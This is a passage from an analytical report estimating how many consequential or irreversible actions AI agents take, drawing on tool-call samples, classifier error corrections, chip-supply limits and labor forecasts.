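| Emails a price quote to a customer | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| Deploys an approved bug fix to a public website | – | Yes | – | Yes | – |
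| Deletes a table of internal notes that has no backup | Yes | – | – | Yes | Yes |
| Pays an approved $12,000 invoice | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| Pays $300 for a hotel room with free cancellation | – | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| Opens a web address that contains a customer's phone number | Yes | Yes | – | – | Yes |
| **Total** | **5** | **6** | **2** | **5** | **7** |

The number of actions that count as consequential ranges from two to seven, depending on the test. Two tests can also give the same total but pick out different actions. Five actions are hard to undo and five change a live system, but only three meet both tests.

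Each test misclassifies some actions. The test for live systems counts the job title, which takes seconds to correct, but misses the email. The money test depends on its threshold, and a $500 threshold would miss the invoice if an agent paid it in thirty instalments of $400. Opening a web address looks like a read, but it irreversibly discloses the phone number to whoever runs the site.

Testing whether an action is irreversible requires information that a log of tool calls may not contain. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration: someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the person or system responsible for the agent must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen the change or acted on it. Deleting a table that has a backup would therefore not count as irreversible. Even a successful restoration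 can do damage. In their experiments, restoring a saved copy of a file erased whatever someone else had written in the meantime.

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) instead treats an action as irreversible if the software running the agent can't itself restore the earlier state. The hotel booking would then count too, because cancelling it needs the hotel's cooperation. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) separates damage that the tools can't undo, such as a deletion or a sent message, from acts that are irreversible because nobody authorised them. If the bug fix had been made without approval, the company could remove it but couldn't change the fact that it was unauthorised. Identifying such acts requires knowing each company's rules.

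### The same tools under different labels

Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools from 20 Model Context Protocol servers into five classes: no effect, restorable, compensable (a further step gives an acceptable result at a limited cost), hard to recover and irreversible. They labelled 115 tools, or 21.5%, irreversible. The share rises to 29% if hard-to-recover tools are included, and to 32% if compensable tools are included as well.

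These labels are drafts made with AI assistance. When Sufi reviewed 148 of the tools, again with AI assistance, the new ratings matched only 75 of the labels, with 67 more severe and six less severe. Much of the disagreement came from assumptions, such as whether an outsider might see the change and who would have to repair it.

Tool developers can also label their own tools. Model Context Protocol (2026) describes four yes-or-no hints: whether a tool changes anything, whether the change is destructive, whether repeating the call is safe, and whether the tool reaches outside systems. Waghmare and Sufi used these hints to assign 481 tools to their classes. This method classifies 154 of the tools as irreversible, compared with 98 under the draft labels, and only 73 tools are on both lists. The lists differ partly because the method treats every change in an outside system as irreversible, including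 one that is free to cancel.

The share of tools that are consequential can differ greatly from the share of calls that are, because an agent may use a search tool a hundred times for every deletion. Waghmare and Sufi also applied several approval rules to 8,761 recorded calls from ordinary runs of two agent benchmarks. A rule covering every call that changes something would have required approval for 1,895 calls (22%), and a rule limited to high-severity calls would have required it for 1,087 (12%). Both shares are far above Anthropic's 0.8%, but benchmark tasks tend to center on a change that the agent has to make.

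### What Anthropic found in 998,481 calls

Anthropic drew its random sample from public API traffic in late 2025 and early 2026. Claude labelled each tool call, using the agent's standing instructions and the conversation up to that point as context.

| Claude's classification | Share of tool calls |
|---|---|
| Appears irreversible, such as an email to a customer | 0.8% |
| Some human in the loop | 73% |
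| At least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval | 80% |
| Software engineering | nearly 50% |
| Some human involvement, on the simplest tasks | 87% |
| Some human involvement, on highly complex tasks | 67% |

Anthropic suggests that the figure falls from 87% to 67% because approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and because complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more freedom.

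Claude also scored each call's risk from 1 to 10, and Anthropic averaged the scores over groups of similar calls. Autonomous cryptocurrency trades averaged 2.2, and deployments of fixes to live web applications averaged 3.6. The deployments scored higher even though developers can usually roll them back and traders usually can't cancel a completed trade, so these scores are a poor measure of whether an action can be reversed.

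Turn lengths in Claude Code give some idea of how long agents work before returning control to a person. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat after mid-January, when the number of users was growing quickly. At TraceLab's pace of 155 calls per agent-hour, a 45-minute turn would include about 116 actions.

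The number of those actions that a person sees in advance depends on the settings. Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default, but new users switch to full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and users who have completed 750 sessions do so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving actions to monitoring them. Monitoring works well for a bad edit to a file but less well for an email, because the customer has already received it by the time anyone interrupts.

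### Which way the limits push

Anthropic's sample covers one American provider, but about 80% of the tokens in the worldwide sum are Chinese. The sample also excludes Claude Code use, which is overwhelmingly programming. Applying the 0.8% figure to all agents therefore assumes that the work on one company's API resembles work that nobody has sampled.

Some of the calls were probably tests, since several of the riskiest groups appear to be security evaluations. If half of the apparently irreversible calls were simulated, the real share of irreversible calls would be about 0.4%.

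The figures for human involvement have errors in both directions. When Anthropic checked Claude's labels by hand, the labels of no human involvement were nearly always right, but some labels of human involvement were wrong. For example, a conversation may contain a person's message only because the agent is moderating it. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. But a customer's software may also hold an outgoing email until an employee approves it, a step that isn't visible from the API.

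The 0.8% is a share of actions, not of tasks, and long tasks contribute more calls to the sample. If every task took 50 actions and 0.8% of actions were irreversible, tasks would average 0.4 irreversible actions each. At most 40% of tasks could then contain at least one, and fewer would if some tasks contained several.

### When the labels are wrong

Claude flagged about 8,000 calls as irreversible, enough to keep sampling error in the reported share to within about 0.02 percentage points. Labeling errors could matter far more, because almost all calls are harmless and wrongly flagging even a small fraction of them would produce many false alarms.

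Let *s* be the true share of irreversible calls, *r* the fraction of them that the classifier catches, and *f* the fraction of all other calls that it wrongly flags. Then

**reported share = *r* × *s* + *f* × (1 − *s*)**

If 0.8% of calls are truly irreversible and the classifier catches them all but wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it flags about 1.8% of calls (0.8% + 0.99%). More than half of the flagged calls are false alarms, even though the classifier labels about 99% of all calls correctly.

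Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, deal with the same problem at Pinterest, where they estimate the share of views that go to posts that break the rules. They conclude that for rare categories the false-alarm rate matters more than the number of missed cases, provided the classifier finds most of them. Solving the equation for the true share gives the correction they use:

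***s* = (reported share − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)**

The table applies it to a reported share of 0.8%.

| Irreversible calls caught | Other calls wrongly flagged | True share |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.8% |
| 100% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 0% | 1.6% |
| 20% | 0% | 4.0% |

Since Claude flagged only 0.8% of all calls, it can't have wrongly flagged much more than 0.8% of the harmless ones. But that share doesn't limit how many irreversible calls it missed, which could be many. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a language model that judged the conversations of transaction agents caught only about a fifth of the defects. Irreversible calls may well be easier to spot than defects, so the 4% in the last row is closer to a cautious upper limit than to a best guess.

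Applying the correction requires measuring *r* and *f*. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates both from a set of cases that people have labelled. The set has to be large when the actions are rare. Measuring a false-alarm rate near 0.4% to within 0.1 percentage points, at 95% confidence, takes about 15,000 harmless calls. A random sample of that size would include only about 120 irreversible calls for estimating the miss rate. Dobi and colleagues reduce the labelling needed by sampling risky-looking items more often and giving each one less weight in the estimate.

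Anthropic's privacy rules also prevent staff from inspecting the underlying calls. The company validated the labels on internal data where it could, but reported no error rates for irreversibility in its post. Until it publishes some, 0.8% is a reasonable central value for the consequential share, with limits of 0.4% and 4%. These figures are based on the test "appears irreversible to Claude", which is narrower than the definition used here, "costly or impossible to undo", so the central value is more likely to be too low than too high.

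### Irreversible and unreviewed

An irreversible action that nobody checked is more worrying than one that a person approved. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) singles out irreversible actions without confirmation as a particularly consequential error. Anthropic's figures seem to allow a quick estimate of the share of calls that fit this description. 0.8% of calls are irreversible and 27% have no human in the loop, so multiplying the two gives about 0.2%.

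That multiplication assumes that people are involved in irreversible calls as often as in other calls, but in the refund example they weren't. One of the refund's seven calls was irreversible (14%), and six ran without anyone's approval (86%). Multiplying these shares gives an estimate that 12% of the calls were both irreversible and unapproved. In fact none were, because the customer had approved the only irreversible call.

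Without knowing how two properties overlap, an analyst can only bound the share of actions that have both. If the separate shares are *a* and *b*, then

**max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) ≤ share with both ≤ min(*a*, *b*)**

If 0.8% of actions are irreversible and 27% are unreviewed, the share that is both lies between 0 and 0.8%. It is 0 if a person was involved in every irreversible action, and 0.8% if nobody was involved in any of them. That is between zero and 8 million of every billion actions. Multiplying the two percentages gives 2.2 million, which is deceptively precise. The upper bound also depends on whether actions are correctly labeled as irreversible. If the true irreversible share is 4%, the bound rises to 4%, provided at least 4% of actions are unreviewed.

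The figure could be lower than 0.2% because companies deliberately put approval steps in front of payments and deletions. It could also be higher, if irreversible actions are concentrated in complex tasks, where human involvement is less common. Anthropic could settle the question for its own traffic by reporting how many of the roughly 8,000 flagged calls had no human involved, since Claude has already labelled both properties. The 80% figure for safeguards doesn't help, because required human approval counts as a safeguard.

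"Some human in the loop" also doesn't mean that a person reviewed the action. They may have started the conversation without seeing the email the agent later sent. Even approval doesn't make a payment reversible, and people sometimes approve the wrong payment. It is therefore better to leave review out of the definition of a consequential action and account for it in the accident rate. Analysts would then need to adjust a rate measured on unsupervised agents before applying it to actions that people check.

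### From tools that read to tools that act

The data on published tools covers many providers and a longer period than Anthropic's sample. Stein sorted 177,436 Model Context Protocol tools by whether they read data, analyse it or change something. Tools that change something rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Among tools from registered companies, the share rose from 21% to 71%.

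Both series are based on downloads, and Stein treats each installation of a server as one use of every tool on it. If a server for controlling a web browser has twenty tools that act, each installation adds twenty uses, even if the agent only opens pages to read them. Stein's category also includes editing files, which coding agents do constantly in their own workspaces. The 65% is therefore compatible with Anthropic's 0.8%. For example, if 40% of all calls went to tools that act and one in fifty of those calls was irreversible, 0.8% of all calls would be irreversible.

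Label errors matter less for Stein's shares. Human experts agreed with the model's sorting 81% of the time. An error of a few percentage points would change a share of 65% only slightly, but it could be larger than a share of 0.8%.

General-purpose tools, such as those that control a browser or a whole computer, accounted for most of the shift, growing from 41% to 50% of downloads. They also make tool counts less informative, because the same click tool can open an article or confirm a purchase. Participants at a workshop held by the American standards agency NIST and its AI centre proposed classifying tools by function, by what they can access and change, or by risk. For a click tool, none of these labels would show what the agent clicked on.

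Payments became much more available to agents between January 2025 and February 2026, but not noticeably faster than other tools. The number of servers that can make payments rose about 34-fold, from 47 to 1,578, but the number of public tools of all kinds rose 36-fold, so the growth in payment servers can be misleading on its own.

Stein also rated the stakes of the occupations that the tools support, using an American survey that asks workers how much their decisions affect other people and their employer. Most tools that take actions support medium-stakes occupations, such as administering computer systems. Finance is the main exception, with more of these tools than expected for such a high-stakes field. In other high-stakes occupations, the tools mostly handle the safer parts of the job. Medical tools, for example, process images but don't authorise prescriptions.

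### Will the share rise as agents spread beyond coding?

Agents that work outside programming have less need for a private workspace and more contact with customers, suppliers and money, so the consequential share of actions should rise as they spread. Coding's declining share of calls can produce only a limited rise by itself. Suppose half of all calls are for coding and 0.8% of all calls are irreversible. Even if no coding calls were irreversible, the rate among the other calls would be 1.6%, so the overall share would at most double if coding disappeared and the other work stayed the same.

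The other work probably won't stay the same. In Anthropic's sample, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each accounted for no more than a few percentage points of calls. If work like the refund grew to a fifth of all actions, and one in ten of those actions was irreversible, the overall share would be

**0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 0.8% ≈ 2.6%**

That is more than three times today's figure, even though each kind of agent behaves as it does now. One in ten is a guess, though it is a little below both the one in seven for the refund and the 12% of benchmark calls that Waghmare and Sufi's high-severity rule would have stopped.

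This spread could be slow. Anthropic notes that software is unusually easy to check because a developer can run it to see whether it works. Checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take nearly as much expertise as doing it, which gives companies a reason to adopt agents slowly. Companies may also require approval for every payment, which would reduce the share of actions that are unreviewed but not the share that are irreversible.

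Better records would replace some of this guesswork. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls on companies that run agents to record how many tasks agents attempt, escalate, correct and reverse. With separate records for each field, an analyst could see how often people undo an agent's mistakes in customer service or finance, instead of using a model to judge from the wording of a tool call.

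Changes in how agents work could also lower the share without making anyone safer. If the shop's agent made ten extra look-ups before each refund, the share of its actions that are consequential would fall from one in seven to one in seventeen, but the number of refunds would stay the same. An analyst who multiplied the new action count by the old share would get more than double the true number of consequential actions.

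## Using chip supply as an upper limit

The world's supply of AI chips sets an upper limit on how much agents can do in a year. The limit also covers companies that publish no token totals and people who run open-weight models on their own hardware, since they need chips too. Agents do less than the limit allows because companies also use chips to train models and choose which advertisements people see, and some chips sit idle.

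### From chips to hours of work

Analysts count chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research organisation Epoch AI, calculates this by comparing the peak number of 8-bit operations each chip can perform per second. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

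Two formulas lead from chips to work:

**tokens a day = chips × share used for inference × operations per second × utilization × 86,400 ÷ operations per token**

**hours of work a day = tokens a day ÷ tokens per human-equivalent hour**

Utilization is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that it reaches in practice, and 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. The number of operations per token is about twice the number of parameters the model activates for each token. Many large models activate only a small fraction of their parameters for each token.

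### Seven million digital workers

In October 2025, Epoch AI used this method to estimate how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run on tasks its models can already do.

| Step | Epoch's figure |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's chips | 1.1 million H100-equivalents (0.8 to 1.4 million) |
| Share used for inference | 44%, or about 480,000 H100-equivalents |
| Utilization | 5% to 30% |
| Operations a day | about 10²⁵ |
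| Operations per token for GPT-5 | 100 to 600 billion |
| Tokens a day | roughly 10 to 100 trillion |

At full speed, 480,000 H100s would perform about 8.2 × 10²⁵ 8-bit operations a day, so Epoch's total corresponds to a utilization of about 12%.

Epoch also estimated the tokens from usage. ChatGPT was probably handling about 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens per message, that is 16 trillion tokens a day, and adding a quarter for the API makes 20 trillion. Epoch's 4 trillion for the API looks too low, since OpenAI reported about 9 trillion a day that month, but OpenAI's count may include cached input. Epoch combined the two methods and got a median of 19 trillion tokens a day.

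Converting tokens into human work is harder. People think at about 380 words a minute, or roughly 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. At that rate, 19 trillion tokens equal the work of about 80 million people. But a model may need more tokens than a person to do the same job. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens for work that takes a person an hour, or 0.8 to 8 million for a working day. That lowers the estimate to between 2.4 and 24 million workers.

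Epoch combined the two conversions and got a median estimate of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The median implies about 2.7 million tokens per working day for each worker, or 340,000 per human-equivalent hour. At that rate, OpenAI's chips could do about 56 million human-equivalent hours of work a day.

The number of tokens per hour is the weakest input to this estimate. Milkweed's *Compute as People* quotes a study of research engineering tasks in which agents used about 29 million input tokens and half a million output tokens per eight-hour run. That is 3.7 million tokens an hour, eleven times Epoch's central figure, though much of it was probably history that the agents' program resent. The figures are closer if only new tokens are counted. The agents in TraceLab used about 900,000 new tokens per agent-hour. If they did three human-equivalent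 hours of work per agent-hour, which is a guess, they used 300,000 new tokens per human-equivalent hour.

### Why comparing chips with brains gives far fewer workers

Some estimates divide a computing budget by the processing power of a human brain instead. Epoch tries this with a brain that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. OpenAI's 10²⁵ operations a day are about 1.2 × 10²⁰ a second, enough for roughly 116,000 brains. This is about 60 times fewer than 7 million workers. (Epoch's post says 500 times, which doesn't match its own figures.)

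The length of the working day explains part of the gap. A brain runs for 24 hours a day and an employee works for eight, so the same operations would cover about 350,000 brains that run only during working hours. That still leaves a 20-fold gap.

The rest comes from the number of operations behind each token. A person thinking at 380 words a minute processes about 8.4 tokens a second, so the brain performs about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ operations per token. Epoch's medians imply about 5.3 × 10¹¹ for GPT-5, or roughly 220 times fewer. But GPT-5 uses about 11 times as many tokens for an hour of work, which reduces the difference to a factor of about 20.

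The brain also handles vision, movement and balance, so its total processing power may be a poor guide to what office work requires. Estimates of that total are also uncertain. For the agents that companies use now, token counts from tasks that models have completed are better evidence.

### Who uses the world's chips

OpenAI has only a small part of the world's computing power. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running by then if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six.

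Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), published in September, estimates how much the five largest frontier developers used for research, training and inference in December 2025:

| Developer | H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
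| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

The medians add up to 6.1 million, or 38% of the 16 million chips in operation. Epoch suggests that much of the rest runs models from smaller developers, open-weight models, image and video generators, and the systems that recommend posts and advertisements. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Google assigns about half of its machine-learning capacity to its cloud business, which rents some of it to other companies. Epoch roughly guesses that about half of Meta's chips serve its core business, mainly recommendations.

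OpenAI divided its chips about equally between inference and research and development in 2025. If all five developers did the same, they had about 3.1 million H100-equivalents for inference. At Epoch's ratio of workers to chips, those chips could support 45 million digital workers. The figure leaves out some chips that run the same models. Microsoft's products based on OpenAI models, for example, may use up to a quarter as much computing power as OpenAI.

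### If every chip ran inference

Scaling Epoch's 7 million workers to all the chips sold by the end of 2025 gives

**7 million × 20 million ÷ 480,000 ≈ 290 million workers**

This assumes that no chips are used to train models or recommend videos, and that none are waiting to be installed. With Epoch's full interval, the result would range from 17 million to 12.5 billion, so the upper end rules out very little.

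Milkweed instead works from prices. In METR's study, about $80 of API use did work that would take a person about 13 hours, or roughly $6 per hour of human work. Renting an H100 on Amazon's cloud cost about twice that an hour, so Milkweed concludes that half an H100-hour can replace one hour of expert work on tasks that models can already do. With 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2024, this gives 8 million hours of human work every hour, compared with about a billion knowledge workers worldwide.

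Milkweed's 8 million workers never stop, though, while Epoch's work eight-hour days, so Milkweed's estimate is equivalent to 24 million of Epoch's workers. The result also depends heavily on the price of the chips. Amazon's price must have been around $12 an hour, but Epoch's documentation estimates that Anthropic paid about $1.95 per H100-equivalent hour in 2024. At that price, $6 buys 3.1 hours. The real requirement is probably lower, because API prices also have to cover the provider's profit and other costs.

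*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?*, a post on the personal blog 01.me, gives a third estimate. It starts with 6 million H200 chips, each of which Epoch counts as one H100-equivalent, and assigns 60% of them to inference. In its estimate, an eight-chip server produces 1,500 tokens a second after an allowance for spare capacity, and each digital employee needs 100 tokens a second. That supports 6.8 million digital employees at any one time, or 0.53 chip-hours per hour of work. The post counts less than a third as many chips as Epoch, but its figure for chip-hours per hour of work is almost the same as Milkweed's.

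This table puts the estimates in the same unit:

| Basis | H100-hours per human-equivalent hour | Eight-hour workers on 20 million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's median | 0.21 | 290 million |
| Milkweed | 0.5 | 120 million |
| 01.me | 0.53 | 110 million |
| Milkweed, at $1.95 per H100-hour | 3.1 | 19 million |
| Brain comparison | 4.2 | 14 million |

The top three estimates agree to within a factor of three, although each relies on rough guesses. All five estimates are below one billion, the number of knowledge workers in the world.

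### Testing the limit against reported tokens

An upper limit should exceed what companies report. With Epoch's assumptions about utilization and model size, 20 million H100-equivalents would process 0.7 to 4.2 quadrillion tokens a day. Companies report a total of 630 trillion (0.63 quadrillion) a day, just under the lower end of that range. The same method works for smaller groups of chips. The table's estimate for Google assumes that half of DeepMind's chips run inference.

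| Chips | H100-equivalents | Limit, trillions of tokens a day | Reported, trillions a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's inference, end of 2025 | 0.87 million | 30 to 180 | 22 (API only, March 2026) |
| Google DeepMind's inference, end of 2025 | 0.79 million | 27 to 165 | 105 (May 2026) |
| All of China's chips | 2.7 million | 94 to 560 | 140 (March 2026) or 500 (June 2026) |
| All chips sold by the end of 2025 | 20 million | 700 to 4,200 | 630 (mid-2026) |

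The token counts for OpenAI and Google are well below the limit set by chip supply. China's count of 500 trillion tokens is hard to reconcile with its supply, because it would require nearly all of the country's chips to run fairly small models all day.

The Chinese chip count comes from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which describes two estimates. The first adds up shipments, smuggling reports, domestic production and access to Western clouds, and reaches 2.7 million chips. The second adds up workloads, which need about 558,000 chips, and reaches 2.8 million by assuming that 20% of the fleet is working at any moment. The close agreement between the two estimates depends on that assumption. The article gives 10% to 30% as the possible range, which would put the second estimate anywhere from 1.9 to 5.6 million.

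The workload estimate makes the problem worse because it assigns only about 431,000 H100-equivalents to inference, including video generation, surveillance and recommendations. On Epoch's assumptions, these chips could process 15 to 90 trillion tokens a day, which is below even the official figure for March.

Smaller models could account for part of the difference. A model with 20 billion active parameters needs about 40 billion operations per token, compared with 100 to 600 billion for GPT-5. If they ran only such models, the 431,000 chips could process about 225 trillion tokens a day.

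Caching could account for much of the rest. In TraceLab, fewer than 5% of tokens needed fresh processing. If half of China's 500 trillion tokens came from agents like these and none of the others were cached, about 260 trillion would need fresh processing. That is close to 225 trillion, and China has probably added chips since ChinaTalk's estimate. The figures can therefore be consistent, but only under assumptions that nobody has confirmed.

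Epoch's figure also covers only the tokens that GPT-5 generates, while the Chinese total probably includes tokens that models take as input. A chip can process many input tokens at once but has to generate an answer one token at a time, so processing input usually makes better use of its computing power.

The limit on actions also depends on whether cached tokens are counted. TraceLab's agents processed about 5,800 new tokens per action. If every chip ran such agents, 0.7 to 4.2 quadrillion new tokens a day would be enough for 44 to 260 trillion actions a year, or 20 to 120 times the central estimate of 2.2 trillion. Including cached tokens raises the figure to 52,000 tokens per action and would lower the limit to between 5 and 29 trillion actions a year, but that treats cached tokens as if they took as much computation as new ones.

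The central estimate of 6.1 billion actions a day is therefore within the limit set by computing power. Those actions would need about 35 trillion new tokens a day, which is 1% to 5% of the limit.

### The memory limit

A limit based only on how many operations chips can perform is too high for agents, because memory can run out first. A chip has to keep an agent's history in memory to reuse it, and has to read that history again for every new token the agent writes. Suppose each stored token takes up 50 kilobytes (an invented figure) and a chip has 130 gigabytes free. The chip can then hold about ten histories of 262,000 tokens. An eleventh agent with a history that long has to wait, or the system has to move another agent's history elsewhere, even if most of the chip's computing power is unused.

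*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) compares chips by memory and the speed of communication between them as well as by operations. The test workload for the resulting index has 262,000 cached tokens and about 1,000 new ones per request, according to the Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). On this measure, an Nvidia GB300 chip can do eight times as much as an H200, a much bigger advantage than its peak speed suggests.

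The index is also theoretical. When Epoch tested it on the model Kimi K3, a GB300 achieved about half the predicted throughput. The index compares chips with each other and doesn't by itself give a worldwide number of agents, so it can't yet replace the limit based on operations. The true limit for long agent sessions is probably lower than 44 to 260 trillion actions a year, and how much lower depends on the length of the histories.

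### What runs out first

Chip supply already seems to constrain the leading developers. Epoch reported in May that the price of renting a chip had risen about 30% in 2026, and that Anthropic had agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) finds that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

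A developer can run short of chips even if agents use only a few percent of the world's computing power. Most chips are owned or contracted by companies that use them for something else, such as selecting Instagram posts, and a developer that needs more this month can't take them over. Each company's share can change over several years, because companies with fast-growing revenue can outbid others for new chips.

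Chip rental prices help show whether chip supply is what limits agent activity. If prices rise while chips are busy, more chips would probably lead to more agent activity. If prices fall and chips sit idle, something else is limiting it.

Demand will often limit the number of agent actions more tightly than chip supply does. An online shop with a thousand refund requests only needs to process a thousand refunds, however many chips it can rent. Demand for programming is more elastic because a developer can always ask for another test or a second version, so computing power is more likely to limit coding agents.

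Poor reliability reduces the amount of useful work agents do more than it reduces exposure, unless it stops companies from using agents at all. Epoch points out that current models can't do many jobs regardless of how much computing power they use, so the 290 million workers could not replace 290 million employees. But an agent that fails still takes actions, and may take more of them as it retries.

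Permission matters most for consequential actions. An agent waiting for a manager to approve a payment uses hardly any computing power, and more chips would not speed up the approval. At the central share of 0.8%, agents take about 18 billion consequential actions a year. Chips could support many times that number, so chip supply gives a useful limit on all actions but almost no limit on consequential ones such as payments, deletions and emails.

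### How fast the limit is rising

Growth rates for chips depend on what an analyst measures:

| Measure | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Computing power of all chips, since 2022 | 3.3 times |
| Computing power of the chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5 times |
| Computing power of all chips, mid-2025 to mid-2026 | 2.6 times |
| Capacity for agents of all chips, mid-2025 to mid-2026 | 4.6 times |
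| Capacity for agents of the chips sold each quarter, mid-2025 to mid-2026 | 3.3 times |

*Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) gives the annual growth factor of 3.3 for all chips, and *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) gives the factor of 2.5. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) uses the new index to measure capacity for agents, and the Russian report gives a 90% interval of 4.2 to 5.1 for that growth.

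Epoch's figures imply that about 12 million H100-equivalents had been sold by mid-2025. Growth of 2.6 times would bring the total to about 31 million by mid-2026, or some 450 million digital workers at Epoch's ratio. Supply is still increasing quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom shipped Google TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the second.

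Capacity for agents will probably grow more slowly than 4.6 times a year. The total can't keep growing faster than the yearly additions to it, and those grew only 3.3 times. Much of the recent jump also came from a single change of chip generation, from the H200 to the GB300, which multiplied inference capacity per chip by eight. Epoch expects the next step, from the GB300 to Nvidia's VR200, to multiply it by about 2.2.

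If agents now use a share *u* of the available capacity, their use grows by a factor *d* each year and capacity grows by a factor *s*, they reach the limit after

**ln(1/*u*) ÷ ln(*d*/*s*) years**

Suppose agents use 5% of capacity, and their use grows sixfold a year while capacity grows 3.3-fold. They would reach the limit in about five years. If they already use 20%, perhaps because memory is scarcer than computing power, they would reach it in less than three.

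Limited funding may slow the growth in chips before then. Epoch expects spending on AI chips and data centers to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, nearly 1% of the world's output. The largest cloud companies have been raising their investment by about 70% a year, and chips become about 30% more cost-effective each year, so new computing power should grow about 2.2 times a year (1.7 × 1.3). Investment would have to more than double each year to keep total growth at four times a year.

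Software efficiency gains could raise the limit faster. Milkweed notes that the price of a million tokens at GPT-4's level fell from about $40 to $0.10 in less than two years. Milkweed calculates that if costs kept falling tenfold a year, the world's chips could match 1% of knowledge workers in 2025, 10% in 2026 and all of them in 2027.

That calculation holds model quality fixed, but companies tend to spend the savings on better models. 01.me forecasts that this will continue through 2027 and that the cost of a digital employee will fall little or not at all. The limit on hours of work depends on operations per token multiplied by tokens per hour. If a new model needs half as many operations per token but three times as many tokens for the same job, the limit falls by a third.

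Electricity is a slower constraint. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that 15 million H100-equivalents need more than 10 gigawatts. Epoch's power figures cover only the chips, and a whole data center draws roughly twice as much, so total demand would be above 20 gigawatts. Epoch's documentation puts power use, including each chip's share of the server equipment, at about 1,450 watts for an H100 and about 2,090 watts for the newer GB200, which counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents. The same electricity therefore supports about 75% more computing power with GB200s.

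Developers are still finding more power each year. OpenAI's data centers grew from 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 1.9 a year later, and the company expects to have at least 10 in 2027. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

01.me argues that chip production will limit agents before electricity does. It describes advanced packaging, which joins processors to their memory, as the tightest step. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC dominates this step, and 01.me predicts that shortages will last until 2029 to 2031. The three main makers of high-bandwidth memory had also sold all their output through 2026. Agents with long histories need a lot of that memory, so a shortage could limit them even if factories made enough processors.

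## Converting forecasts of automated labor into tasks and actions

Chip supply limits how much work agents could do. Labor forecasts instead estimate how much work AI will take over. They come in three forms, none of which gives a number of actions, so an analyst has to derive one from the forecast.

| What the forecast gives | Steps to a number of actions a year |
|---|---|
| Share of working hours automated | Total hours × share × actions per human-equivalent hour |
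| Number of AI workers | Workers × hours each runs × speed relative to a person × actions per human-equivalent hour |
| Date of a capability | Hours of work the capability covers × share that companies have handed over by the year in question × actions per human-equivalent hour |

### From hours to actions

With tasks as an intermediate step, the conversion is

**hours automated ÷ mean task length = tasks**

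**tasks × actions per task = actions**

If the world's one billion knowledge workers each work 2,000 hours a year, they work 2 trillion hours in total. Automating 5% of that would give agents 100 billion human-equivalent hours of work a year. If the average task equals one hour of human work and takes an agent 50 actions, agents would complete 100 billion tasks and take 5 trillion actions. If the average task equals four hours and takes 150 actions, they would complete 25 billion tasks and take 3.75 trillion actions.

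Making tasks four times as long cuts the number of tasks by 75% but the number of actions by only 25%, because the table assumes that actions per task triple each time the length quadruples.

| Mean task length | Actions per task | Tasks a year | Actions a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 17 | 400 billion | 6.7 trillion |
| 1 hour | 50 | 100 billion | 5 trillion |
| 4 hours | 150 | 25 billion | 3.75 trillion |
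| 16 hours | 450 | 6.25 billion | 2.8 trillion |

Across these rows, the number of tasks varies 64-fold, but the number of actions varies only 2.4-fold. If actions per task grew in exact proportion to task length, task length would cancel out and only the number of actions per human-equivalent hour would matter. An analyst whose accident rate is per action can therefore estimate that number directly, without first working out the number of tasks.

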